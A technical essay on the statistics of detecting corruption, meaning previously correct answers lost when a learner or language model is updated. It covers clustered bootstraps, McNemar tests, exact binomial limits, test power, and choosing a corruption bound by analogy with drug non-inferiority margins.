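Suppose the 160 at-risk questions in the running example cover 32 documents with five questions each, and the 8 corruptions fall in only two documents, five in one and three in the other. A bootstrap over questions still gives an interval of about 2% to 9%. A bootstrap over documents gives 0% to 13%. The lower end is 0% because 13% of the resamples contain neither damaged document, and the upper end is higher because some resamples contain one of them several times. Damage to two documents is much less evidence about other documents than eight separate losses would be.

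Which groups to resample again depends on the population. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats the 14 subjects of the MMLU-Pro benchmark as groups. It multiplies the number of questions needed to separate two models by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the average group size and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. With about 859 questions per subject, even a correlation of 0.001 would raise the requirement by 86%. This adjustment makes sense if the 14 subjects are treated as a sample of subjects in general. The subjects should stay fixed if the evaluator cares only about those 14, because they are then the whole population of subjects.

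### Seeds and items together

| Claim | What to resample | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| This trained learner, on similar items | Items, or whole groups of related items | The training run |
| This training method, on these items | Seeds | The items |
| This training method, on similar items | Seeds and items | Neither |

A study that trains once can support only the first claim. *CodeLift* (2026) trained one model with each method and made eight attempts at every software problem. It states that its intervals measure variation across problems, with the trained models and the attempts held fixed. Repeated attempts do not remove the need to resample by item. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) recommends resampling whole problems, never pooling their runs, and spending any budget left after a small pilot on more problems.

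For the third claim, *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* (2026) applies one draw of items to all seeds in each resample, because every seed answers the same questions and an unusually fragile question hurts all of them. If each seed had its own draw, lucky and unlucky draws would partly cancel across seeds, and the interval would be too narrow.

Confidence intervals often rest on too few seeds. *Commutator Memory* (2026) tested a correction to a language model's training on six pairs of datasets, with three seeds per pair and ten trials per seed. All six intervals lay above zero when the trials were treated as independent, but only three did when the trials were grouped by seed.

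Even those grouped intervals are probably too narrow. When three seeds are resampled with replacement, any given seed is drawn all three times in 1 of 27 resamples, or 3.7%. That is more than the 2.5% cut from each end of a 95% percentile interval, so the limits for an average over three seeds are the worst and best seed results. If results vary symmetrically around the true average, that range contains it only 75% of the time. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) has the same problem because its prompts came from only three or four sentence templates. It reports one interval that resamples templates and another that resamples items, and relies on neither alone. *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* accepts a finding only if the joint bootstrap and the wider interval over seeds agree.

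### Mixed models

A generalized linear mixed model, the approach that Keller and colleagues demonstrate on 22 language models, estimates the variation between questions and the variation between attempts at one question in a single equation. For an update, the equation could be

$$\log\frac{p_{it}}{1-p_{it}}=\alpha+\beta t+u_i+v_i t,$$

where $p_{it}$ is the solve rate of item $i$ before ($t=0$) or after ($t=1$) the update, $\alpha$ sets the overall level, $u_i$ describes how easy the item is and $v_i$ how the update shifts it. The coefficient $\beta$ gives only the average shift. Corruption and gain depend on how widely the $v_i$ vary, so a model without them would hide what the evaluator wants to know.

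According to NIST, these statistical models give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy when their assumptions hold. They can also reveal differences between tests with similar average scores. The language models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, but they answered individual questions about tables more consistently than questions about logical fallacies. A frozen control should therefore show a higher noise floor on the fallacy task.

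This approach requires extra assumptions. It usually assumes that the $v_i$ follow a bell curve, which fits a small shift in many items better than it fits the destruction of 8 facts with the other 152 unchanged. It makes sense to also run a paired bootstrap, as *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) does after fitting a mixed model to the same systems tested in two ways.

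### Losses against gains

In 1947 Quinn McNemar observed that only items with different results in two runs can show which run did better. In the example these are the 22 questions that changed. If the update were as likely to spoil an answer as to improve one, each change would be like a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 14 would be

$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{8}\binom{22}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{22}\approx 0.29$$

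The rise in accuracy could therefore easily be chance. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, which assumes that the items are independent. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) describes a robot experiment in which each scene supplied three pairs of runs. It relied on intervals computed by resampling whole scenes, because McNemar's p-values might be too small.

McNemar's test and the bootstrap sometimes seem to give conflicting results. *TEMPER* (2026) reports a result that was significant by McNemar's test although its bootstrap interval touched zero. The likely explanation is that the result was borderline, and a bootstrap limit can land exactly on zero because net losses are whole numbers. The paper suggests that the test can be more powerful, but this is unlikely to explain the result because the bootstrap uses a slightly smaller standard error than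 the test.

### Detecting a small decline

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation to test whether a language model got worse after it was made cheaper to run, for example by storing its numbers less precisely. The paper uses only one side of McNemar's test, the probability of at least as many losses as were observed, because the test is meant to detect only declines.

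To combine several benchmarks, they calculate three p-values. The pooled test adds up all losses and all gains, and works best when the damage is spread evenly. The max drop test takes the benchmark with the most lopsided losses and simulates how often chance alone would produce an imbalance that large among that many benchmarks. Fisher's method combines the separate p-values through $-2\sum\ln p_i$ and lies between the other two. A variant counts as degraded if any of the three p-values is below 5%. In theory this rule could raise the false alarm rate to 15%, although it stayed lower in most of their simulations.

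The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. The unmodified model answered 10,728 correctly, and the corruption rates follow from the published counts.

| Variant | Losses | Gains | Change in accuracy (points) | Corruption rate | Pooled p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, run again | 163 | 168 | +0.02 | 1.5% | 0.63 |
| 8-bit weights only | 577 | 549 | −0.11 | 5.4% | 0.21 |
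| 8-bit weights and activations (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 | 10.2% | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 | 11.6% | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | −1.73 | 16.9% | below 0.0001 |

The test detected a fall of 0.79 points that a rule of thumb allowing up to 2 points would have missed. On a larger model, it detected a fall of 0.29 points (453 losses against 395 gains). The ways of combining results across benchmarks disagreed on the variant with 8-bit weights. This variant had 17 losses and 4 gains on one science benchmark, so the max drop test and Fisher's method both gave p-values of about 0.01, while the pooled test did not reach significance.

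None of this measures corruption. The FP8 variant lost 10.2% of the answers that had been right, but it passed the test because it gained about as many. Kübler and colleagues regard this as the correct outcome. They object to counting changed answers because harmless rounding also changes some, which they say leaves no principled baseline for the count. A frozen control provides that baseline. The same model, run again or on different hardware and software, had corruption rates of 1.5% to about 3%, far below the FP8 variant's rate. The update in the running example would also pass the test, with a one-sided p-value of 0.93 despite its 8 losses.

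### When a difference is not significant

On the 160 at-risk questions, the updated learner lost 6 that the frozen copy got right, and the frozen copy lost 3 that the updated learner got right. McNemar's test gives $p=0.51$. The difference in corruption rates and its approximate interval are

$$\frac{6-3}{160}\pm1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{6+3-(6-3)^2/160}}{160}$$

or 1.9 points, from −1.8 to 5.5. A paired bootstrap gives almost the same limits. The data are compatible with an update that did no damage, and equally with one that spoiled about 9 of the 160 answers. If updates like this really caused twice as many separate losses as noise did, a test with nine such questions would reach significance only about one time in seven.

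A non-significant change in the average is even weaker evidence that individual items are safe. Liu and colleagues had their agents repeat 30 tasks under the same conditions. The average score differed by 3.3 points, with a confidence interval from −16.7 to 23.3, but 9 of the 30 results switched between right and wrong.

To claim that an update did little damage, an evaluator must show that the upper end of the confidence interval for corruption is below the corruption bound. Kübler and colleagues similarly note that a model that barely passes their threshold may still be slightly worse. All these intervals assume a single planned test, so they must be wider if the test is repeated after every update.

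### Ratios of small counts

The corruption-to-learning ratio in the example is 8/14, or 0.57. Losses made up 36% of the 22 changes, with a Clopper–Pearson interval from 17% to 59%. A share $s$ of losses corresponds to a ratio of $s/(1-s)$, so the interval for the ratio runs from 0.21 to 1.46. This range extends from gaining nearly five items for each one lost to losing about three for every two gained.

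With smaller counts, a single item can reverse the conclusion. One loss and two gains make a ratio of 0.5, but if one of the gains had been a loss, the ratio would be 2. In a test of 200 items with two gains, 13% of bootstrap resamples contain no gains, so their ratio is undefined. Leaving them out removes the results that look worst for the update. *AllocBench* (2026), which measures how agents choose tools, has a similar problem with runs whose denominator is zero. It drops them from one measure, but in another it sums the numerators and denominators over all runs before dividing, which keeps every run.

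Very small denominators are as much of a problem as zeros. *PAPER2LLM++* measures retention as the improvement that remains at the end of training divided by the improvement just after the update, and it leaves out updates with no improvement. If a score rises from 50.0 to 50.1 and ends at 49.1, the retention is −900%, and one such update can dominate an average. Leaving out updates with no improvement also favours those that scored well by chance on the first test, and their scores then tend to fall.

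The share of changes that were losses, reported alongside the two counts, is a safer summary than the ratio because it always lies between 0 and 1 and is undefined only when nothing has changed.

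## What a small reference set can and cannot show

If an update corrupts none of 30 at-risk items, the paired bootstrap interval and the simple interval (the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) both run from 0% to 0%. But if the true corruption rate were 5%, an update would still corrupt none of the 30 items about one time in five.

An exact binomial limit avoids this problem. If $p$ is the true rate and the items are independent, the chance that all $n$ at-risk items survive is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

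$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 30 items, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 9.5%. A one-sided limit puts the whole 5% chance of error on the upper side, which suits testing whether corruption stays below a bound. The two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval reaches 11.6%.

### The rule of three

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the limit is roughly $3/n$. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule for more than 30 patients and urged surgeons to remember it when reading reports of operations without complications. For 30 items, the rule gives 10% instead of the exact 9.5%.

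The table shows how many at-risk items an evaluator needs to exclude a given corruption rate with 95% confidence.

| Rate to exclude | Items needed with no losses | Items needed with one loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 3% | 99 | 157 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

These sizes assume that each item is an independent chance for a loss. If the 30 questions cover six documents, and an update damages either everything the learner knew about a document or none of it, there are only six independent chances and the limit is 39%.

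Xu and colleagues faced the same choice of what to count when they checked a statistical test that flags problems on which a model has improved. The test flagged nothing in eleven evaluations of the frozen model on 60 problems. They put the upper limit on false alarms at 24% per evaluation, based on the eleven evaluations, or 0.5% per test, based on all 660 tests of single problems.

### How often a good update passes

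Even a good update usually corrupts something, so a plan that allows no losses will often reject it. Consider an update with a true corruption rate of 1%, tested against a corruption bound of 3%. It passes if the one-sided 95% limit is below 3%. The largest number of losses $c$ that still passes is the largest for which a true rate of 3% would produce $c$ or fewer losses at most 5% of the time. The power of the test, here the chance that the 1% update passes, is

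$$\sum_{x=0}^{c}\binom{n}{x}\,0.01^x\,0.99^{\,n-x}$$

| At-risk items | Most losses that pass | Chance that the 1% update passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | cannot pass | 0% |
| 100 | 0 | 37% |
| 160 | 1 | 52% |
| 200 | 1 | 40% |
| 300 | 3 | 65% |
| 303 | 4 | 81% |
| 400 | 6 | 89% |
| 500 | 8 | 93% |

With 50 items, even finding no corruption can't rule out a corruption rate of 3%. With 100 items, an update whose true rate is 1%, only a third of that bound, still fails the test 63% of the time, so failing it is weak evidence of damage.

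Power doesn't rise steadily with set size, because losses come in whole numbers. Sets of 160 and 200 items both allow only one loss, but a second loss is more likely in the larger set, so it has less power. The smallest set with at least 80% power has 303 at-risk items. If the true loss rate were 2% instead of 1%, the evaluator would need about 1,600.

The table counts only losses that the update causes. In the running example, the frozen copy got 5 of the 160 at-risk questions wrong (3.1%), so a test of single answers would usually reject even an unchanged learner at a bound of 3%. The evaluator would first have to reduce the noise, for instance by measuring solve rates.

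### The items that can change

Only at-risk items can be corrupted, so the size of the whole reference set can be misleading. A learner with 80% accuracy needs about 379 questions to supply 303 at-risk items, while one with 20% accuracy needs about 1,515.

Xu and colleagues predicted in advance that training on majority answers would corrupt more where those answers were less reliable. On the AIME competition problems, only 26 to 30% of the majority answers were right, yet the training corrupted nothing, and they describe the prediction as falsified. But the AIME result barely tested it, because the model had solved only 8 of the 60 problems before training. With no losses among 8 problems, the upper limit on the corruption rate is 31%. The rate on ordinary benchmark problems was 1.2%, so even a tenfold increase could easily have gone unseen.

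A small set also makes conclusions depend on single answers. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (Shepard, 2026), a language model answered 160 questions from eight saved readings of patient records joined together. Accuracy was 26.25 points lower than with the readings used separately, and removing duplicated start markers recovered 13.75 points. The label for this result depended on recovering half the loss, or 13.125 points, a threshold it cleared by 0.625 points, or one question. The finding that removing the markers helped was more secure, since it stayed significant whichever single answer changed.

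When an evaluator compares losses with gains, the effective sample size is the number of items whose results changed. NVIDIA's *Comparing Evaluation Runs*, a guide to its evaluation software, uses the example of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. If two models agree on 90% of them, only about 16 results differ. At least 12 of those 16 must be losses for a one-sided McNemar test to be significant at 5%. The test has about an 80% chance of a significant result only if the true rate of losses among changes is four in five, which would lower accuracy by nearly 6 points. With four or fewer changed results, the test can't be significant even if all of them are losses. NVIDIA's software reports "inconclusive" when there is too little data, which is safer than treating the lack of a significant decline as a pass.

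Xu and colleagues ran into this limit when they compared STaR with training on majority answers. Their pilot on 112 problems gave 24 changes. Losses made up 42% of the changes with STaR and 54% with majority answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, they needed about 249 changes per method.

The larger study used 1,163 problems, which gave 255 changes for STaR and 233 for majority answers. Losses made up 42% of the changes for STaR and 38% for majority answers, which reversed the order seen in the pilot, but the difference was not significant ($p=0.41$). Detecting a true difference of four points would take roughly 2,600 changes per method, so the study can't show that the two methods do equal damage. A pilot is useful for estimating how often items change, but its estimate of a difference is too noisy to plan around. The evaluator should instead choose a sample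 large enough to detect the smallest difference that would matter.

### Ten prompts, then fifty

Xu and colleagues also tested whether self-training made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. On a set of ten prompts, the refusal rate fell by 10 percentage points after STaR training, which agreed with earlier reports that self-training erodes safety. But a single prompt changing from refusal to compliance would be enough to cause that drop.

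They then wrote a set of 50 prompts, asked each one four times, and ran the whole test three times on the same saved models. For STaR, the refusal rate changed by −5.0, −1.0 and −0.5 points. They calculated intervals for the last two runs, and neither extended below −8.5 points, so the new test did not reproduce the original finding.

The results for training on majority answers are less clear. The changes were −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, and the second was statistically significant, with a confidence interval from −19.6 to −3.4. Xu and colleagues conclude that any change is smaller than about 11 points, but that figure is roughly the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time, not an upper confidence limit. The second run's interval includes much larger falls.

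Repeated answers to the same prompt also tend to agree. Xu and colleagues estimate that this made the variance 1.8 to 2.8 times as large as it would be for independent answers, so the 200 answers in each test gave only about as much information as 71 to 111 independent ones. They conclude that a better test would need more prompts, not more answers per prompt.

### Standard intervals on small tests

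Many evaluations calculate confidence intervals with the normal approximation, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error. This relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the approximation on simulated language-model evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. They drew the true accuracies evenly from 0 to 100% and counted how often each interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely, while Wilson's interval and a simple Bayesian one performed well. Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

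Corruption is harder to measure than accuracy because its true rate is usually close to zero. With 160 at-risk items and a true rate of 1%, one test in five shows no losses. The normal interval then has zero width and misses the true rate, so it contains the true rate only about 80% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works when its assumptions hold, but argue that it is hard to tell in advance how many questions are enough and that the better methods are just as easy to use. Their title puts the limit at a few hundred questions, but they deliberately give no exact number.

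Related questions can make a confidence interval less reliable than using the wrong formula does. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used school mathematics problems generated from templates, so some problems differed only in details such as names and numbers. The standard 95% interval contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 problems from 100 templates, but only 51% of the time with 100 problems from ten templates. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, still too low because there were only ten to resample. Widening the interval according to the similarity measured in a separate pilot gave coverage of 93 to 98%.

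### What a Bayesian interval assumes

A Bayesian interval combines the test results with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate was before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After $x$ losses among $n$ at-risk items, the updated distribution for the corruption rate is $\mathrm{Beta}(1+x,\,1+n-x)$. With no losses among 30 items, its upper 95% limit is 9.2%, close to the exact limit of 9.5%.

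Other priors that statisticians call "noninformative" give different limits. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%, lowers the limit for those 30 items to 6.2%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that with 20 items and no events, such priors can give limits from almost zero to 13.3%.

Winkler and colleagues recommend using prior knowledge when estimating the rate of a rare event. In their example, 167 patients received a new contrast agent for medical imaging and none had a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the reaction rate at 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a prior based on that figure lowers the limit to 0.11%. They consider using this prior more honest than using a uniform one, which puts half its weight on reaction rates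 above 50%.

A developer could likewise base a prior on the corruption caused by earlier updates. This is reasonable for deciding whether to release the next update, when that update resembles the earlier ones. It is less suitable for proving that the new update is safe, because a new kind of training or data may behave differently. The exact limit is better for a claim that rests on the new test alone.

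### Why more attempts cannot replace more items

If every item gets $k$ attempts, the variance of the estimated average change in solve rate across $n$ items is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{attempts}}}{nk}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{items}}$ measures how much the update's true effect varies between items, and $\sigma^2_{\text{attempts}}$ measures how much the results vary between attempts at the same item. More attempts per item reduce only the second term, while more items reduce both.

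An update could erase 5% of what the learner knew and leave the rest unchanged. An evaluator who happened to choose 30 unaffected questions could then ask each one 1,000 times and get 30,000 right answers. The upper limit for the corruption rate would still be 9.5%, because repeating those questions gives no information about the ones left out.

Variants of one question have a similar weakness. In Qiu's data, problems from the same template had a correlation of 0.74. By the standard formula, 100 problems from ten templates gave only about as much information as 13 unrelated ones, even though the model attempted each problem 16 times. Other sources of correlation matter less. For example, 40 repair tasks from two software projects gave about as much information as 26 random tasks. These figures describe accuracy, and corruption may cluster differently, so an evaluator should estimate the correlation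 for corruption from the changes that earlier updates caused.

Extra attempts still help separate real changes from noise on the items in the set, but a claim about similar items outside it requires more items.

### Items near the decision boundary

An evaluator who can't use a larger set will see more changes by choosing questions that the learner gets right only some of the time. Xu and colleagues' borderline problems gave about 21 changes per 100 problems, and ordinary benchmark problems gave about 2. A set chosen this way can detect a disturbance that a random set of the same size would miss.

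However, an enriched set does not estimate everyday corruption. Suppose an update corrupts 12 of 100 borderline items and 1 of 100 that the learner had answered reliably. The pooled rate is 6.5%. If only a tenth of the at-risk questions in ordinary use are borderline, the everyday rate is

$$0.1\times12\%+0.9\times1\%=2.1\%$$

Most of the uncertainty in this figure comes from the reliable items, which make up nine tenths of ordinary use but had only one loss. Adding more borderline items would hardly make the estimate more precise.

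A good result on borderline items doesn't prove that other items are safe. If an update slightly shifts everything the learner does, borderline answers will probably change first. But if the update teaches the learner a false fact about one drug, it can overwrite an answer the learner used to give every time, and a reference set enriched with borderline items may not include that answer.

### Stratified and anchor sets

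In a stratified set, the evaluator decides in advance how many items to take from each group, such as each difficulty level. The evaluator can then use the weights in the calculation above to convert the group results into a rate for everyday use, provided they know how common each group is in that use. The mixed models of Keller and colleagues also estimate each item's difficulty, which can help the evaluator form the groups.

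Weighting the results by difficulty can help even after a random draw. In Qiu's study of software tasks, it reduced the standard deviation of a score on 40 random tasks from 7.1 points to about 5.5, which is roughly the precision of 67 unweighted random tasks. But claims about individual groups don't become more precise, because each group is still small. A group with ten at-risk items and no losses, for example, has an upper limit of 26% on its loss rate.

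Item-response theory, a method from educational testing, goes further in reducing the number of items. It models the chance of a right answer from the learner's ability and the item's difficulty. With results from many earlier models, an evaluator can choose a few anchor items that predict the score on the full set. (Qiu mentions tinyBenchmarks, a 2024 project, among efforts to evaluate models with fewer items.)

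Anchor items can greatly reduce the testing needed to estimate average accuracy. The estimate depends on the updated learner having the same pattern of easy and hard items as the earlier models, and corruption can change that pattern. If an update erases three facts about one drug, overall ability barely changes, and the predicted score will not reveal the loss unless the anchors include those facts. An evaluator can use anchors to check for a general decline, but not to count corrupted items outside the anchor set.

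### Pooling related sets

Small sets can also be combined. Three sets with 50 at-risk items each and no losses each have an upper limit of 5.8%. Pooled, they have 150 items and an upper limit of 2.0%. This limit applies to the average rate over the three sets, even if their true rates differ, but not to each set individually. For example, if two sets had no corruption and the third had a rate of 5.8%, the average would still be below 2.0%.

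Bowyer and colleagues recommend analysing the parts of a benchmark separately, because results from different tasks don't come from one uniform population. Similarly, in drug safety, the rule of three also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age group or gender, with the size of the subgroup as $n$, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If a reference set mixes tax rules, drug doses and film titles, an evaluator making a claim about drug doses can count only the at-risk questions about drug doses.

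## Choosing the corruption bound

An evaluator can calculate a corruption rate and its interval from test results, but not how much corruption is acceptable. Somebody has to choose that limit, called the corruption bound.

Drug regulators face a similar choice with non-inferiority trials. When a serious illness already has an effective treatment, giving patients a placebo is usually unethical, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one and try to show that it isn't much worse. The largest acceptable loss of effectiveness is the non-inferiority margin. A corruption bound is a non-inferiority margin for an update, where the learner from the baseline run takes the place of the existing drug.

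### How regulators justify a margin

An ordinary trial starts from the assumption that two treatments are equally good and looks for evidence of a difference. Under the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, a non-inferiority trial starts from the assumption that the new drug is worse by at least the margin, and the data have to refute this. If $\kappa$ is the true corruption rate and $b$ the bound, the hypotheses for an update are

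$$H_0:\ \kappa\ge b\qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ \kappa<b.$$

The burden of proof then falls on whoever wants to release the update, rather than on whoever doubts it, as it would if the evaluator only looked for a significant difference. Looking only for a significant difference would also make the weakest tests the easiest to pass, because a test with ten questions hardly ever finds one. According to E9, the international guideline on trial statistics, it is inappropriate to conclude non-inferiority from a non-significant difference.

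The FDA derives the margin from two quantities. M1 is the whole benefit of the existing drug over a placebo, and M2 is the largest clinically acceptable loss of that benefit. In one example, the existing drug was streptokinase, which dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. In pooled trials, it lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower 95% confidence limit of 2.1. The FDA took the cautious 2.1 as M1 and decided that a new drug had to keep at least half of it, so M2 was 1.05 points, or about one extra death per 95 patients. Reteplase met this margin and gained approval.

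For a learner, the rough counterpart of M1 is the gain from the last update. If that update raised accuracy by 3 points, a margin of 5 points would let the next update leave the learner less accurate than it was before either update. In *Suffering from a Non-inferiority Complex?*, Nettiksimmons makes the same argument about successive versions of a website. This argument only sets an upper limit on the margin, and the evaluator still has to decide how much loss within that limit is acceptable.

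The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft whose consultation closed in May 2026, also covers trials of safety, where the margin is an acceptable increase in risk. Corruption resembles a side effect, so these trials are the closer model. The agency warns against choosing a margin purely as a fraction of a drug's benefit, because a large benefit doesn't make a large loss acceptable. By the same reasoning, answering 95% of questions correctly doesn't by itself justify letting a learner lose more of them than a weaker one.

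### Three verdicts

An update meets the bound if the whole confidence interval for corruption lies below the bound, and breaks it if the whole interval lies above. If the bound lies inside the interval, the result is undecided. In the running example, the learner lost 8 of 160 at-risk items, which gives a Wilson interval of 2.6% to 9.6%.

| Bound | Verdict from the interval | Verdict from the observed rate of 5% |
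|---|---|---|
| 10% | met | met |
| 6% | undecided | met |
| 5% | undecided | met, with nothing to spare |
| 4% | undecided | broken |
| 2% | broken | broken |

Comparing the observed rate with the bound always gives a verdict, even when the data can't support one. An update with a true corruption rate of 7% would pass a 5% bound about one time in five, by showing 8 or fewer losses among 160 items. To pass by the interval, it would need 2 or fewer losses, which would happen less than once in a thousand tests. But the interval also leaves many good updates undecided. An update with a true rate of 3% would pass by the interval only about 14% of the time.

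Both regulators normally use a two-sided 95% interval, so a drug that is worse by exactly the margin passes about 2.5% of the time. The set sizes calculated earlier used a one-sided 95% limit, which allows such a pass 5% of the time. Under the regulators' stricter convention, an evaluator needs 122 at-risk items without a loss, instead of 99, to exclude a loss rate of 3%.

An update that does a little damage is also harder to show to be within the bound than one that does none, because it lies closer to the bound. Nettiksimmons reverses this in an example with a margin of 0.1 points on a satisfaction scale. Each version of a product needs 2,103 ratings if the two are equally good, but Nettiksimmons says 1,737 are enough if the new version is really 0.01 points worse. The correct number is about 2,600, because the 0.01 should be subtracted from the margin, and the calculation adds it.

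An undecided result does not justify accepting the new version, so the developer can keep the old one or test more items under a plan that allows for the second look. The FDA allows some judgement near M2. If a trial was supposed to rule out a loss of half the benefit but ruled out only a loss of 52%, the agency may still accept the drug. It allows none for M1, because if the trial fails to rule out a loss of M1, the drug might have no effect at all.

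In one of the FDA's illustrations, the confidence interval for the loss lies entirely between zero and the margin, so the new drug is worse than the existing one but still counts as non-inferior. Nettiksimmons quotes European guidelines that use this case to check the margin. If such a result would seem unacceptable, the margin is too wide. An evaluator considering a bound of 10% can ask whether they would release an update whose corruption they knew to be between 6% and 9%.

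Poor testing can also make an update pass. Running a non-inferiority trial badly tends to make the two drugs look alike, which counts as success, whereas the same mistakes in an ordinary trial tend to hide a real benefit. Regulators therefore want evidence of assay sensitivity, the ability of a trial to detect a difference that exists. A reference set would lack assay sensitivity if its questions had nothing to do with the update, or if its grader accepted almost any answer. In medicine, the most direct check is to give a third group of patients a placebo. An evaluator can similarly test a deliberately damaged copy of the learner, such as one trained on wrong answers to related questions. If the damaged copy also meets the bound, the evaluator can't use the test to clear the update.

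### Grounds for the number

The strongest ground is the harm that a lost answer does. Let $V$ be the number of questions per month that the learner used to answer correctly, $h$ the average harm when one of them goes wrong, and $H$ the most additional harm per month that the organisation will accept. The bound is then

$$b=\frac{H}{hV}.$$

With 8,000 such questions, €5 of harm per wrong answer and a limit of €1,200, the bound is 3%. If one wrong answer in a hundred also causes a loss of €2,000, the average harm rises to €25 and the bound falls to 0.6%. Rare but expensive errors can therefore add more to the total harm than common ones, and leaving them out makes the bound far too loose. The FDA similarly wants a stricter margin when a failed treatment has irreversible consequences. A wrong answer that a user notices and corrects within a minute justifies a looser bound than one that ends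 up in a tax return.

The harm calculation starts from an absolute number of lost answers but converts it to a share of the at-risk items, which usually transfers better between learners of different ability. Similarly, the FDA prefers relative measures in trials of heart drugs because absolute differences vary more with the underlying death rate.

Losses that users already tolerate are weaker evidence for a bound. The European Medicines Agency asks researchers to refer to earlier trials in which a difference of a given size was clinically irrelevant, and recommends consulting experts or patient representatives. An evaluator could likewise use earlier updates that had a known corruption rate and drew no complaints. But users may not have noticed the wrong answers, or may have left without complaining. The learner's overall error rate is an even worse guide, because people who use a learner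 that gets 20% of questions wrong may have learned where it tends to fail, while corruption creates errors where they trusted it.

The noise floor shows which bounds on raw corruption are too strict to be useful. In the running example the frozen copy lost 3.1% of the at-risk items, so a bound of 2% would require the updated learner to be more stable than the old one. But losses as large as the floor aren't necessarily harmless, and using the floor as the bound would allow an unstable learner more corruption than a stable one. Kübler and colleagues cite a finding that the accuracy of reasoning models can deviate by up to 9% even when a change to the model counts as lossless. A developer who used that figure as the bound could release an update that actually lowered accuracy by nine points.

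The size of the reference set is a poor reason for choosing a bound, because the harm to the learner's users doesn't depend on how many questions the evaluator wrote. With 50 at-risk items and no losses, the upper end of the exact two-sided interval is 7.1%, so an evaluator with a small set may be tempted to choose a bound of 8%. The European Medicines Agency says that when no feasible trial can exclude a relevant loss, researchers should admit this instead of defining "an arbitrary achievable margin". An evaluator with 50 items can likewise keep a bound of 3% and report that the result is undecided. Regulators haven't always followed this principle. The FDA acknowledges that heart-drug trials usually aim to show that half of the benefit is preserved, at least partly because showing more would require impractically large trials.

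Convention is also a weak basis for the bound, because a conventional margin depends on circumstances that may not apply elsewhere. Antibiotic trials commonly use a margin of 10 to 15 percentage points because antibiotics tend to be far better than a placebo. That reason doesn't apply to a learner that answers questions about drug doses. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin*, which the 2025 draft is meant to replace, already warned that no rule could cover every clinical situation. A developer can't easily adjust a convention to suit the results, but a dated record of the bound gives the same protection.

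EFSPI, the federation of European statisticians in the drug industry, objected to the FDA's 2010 draft, arguing that the choice of how much benefit to preserve is subjective and often poorly understood. It wanted M1 alone to be sufficient. That description is fair, but a learner has no equivalent of a placebo trial that would remove the need for judgement. A bare figure of 5% is no less subjective than a bound calculated from harm, but the calculation at least lets others see the judgement and dispute each part of it.

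### Thresholds in use

The Alan Turing Institute's *Continual Learning Stability Testing* describes acceptable forgetting as dependent on the application and gives no number. Software that automatically blocks or approves an update needs a number, and the guides to NVIDIA's evaluation tools contain several.

| Use | Largest drop in the average score | Reason in the guides |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two runs, default | 5 points | none |
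| Comparing two runs after fine-tuning or compression | 1 point | for cases where one point matters |
| Release decision, critical benchmarks | 1 point | the benchmarks are critical |
| Release decision, supporting benchmarks | 1.5 points | the benchmarks are less important |
| Check after each change to training or prompts | 2 points | none |
| Quick test with 50 problems | 10 points | none based on harm |
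| Standard test with 100 problems | 5 points | none based on harm |
| Test with the full dataset | 3 points | none based on harm |

The last three rows come from NVIDIA's *CI Regression Gate*, a guide to automatic checks on proposed software changes. The permitted drop shrinks as the number of problems grows, so the thresholds seem to reflect how small a drop each test can detect. The guide notes that more problems reduce sampling variance but doesn't explain why a 10-point drop would be acceptable in a quick test.

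NVIDIA's tool gives one of four verdicts when it compares two runs. PASS means the tool found no evidence of a meaningful decline. WARN means the decline is statistically significant but smaller than the threshold, and BLOCK means it is significant and larger than the threshold. INCONCLUSIVE means there is too little data to detect a decline of that size. WARN is useful because it flags an update that is probably worse but within the tolerance. PASS is weaker than "met" under the three-verdict rule, because finding no evidence of a decline doesn't show that any decline is below the threshold. The INCONCLUSIVE verdict reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

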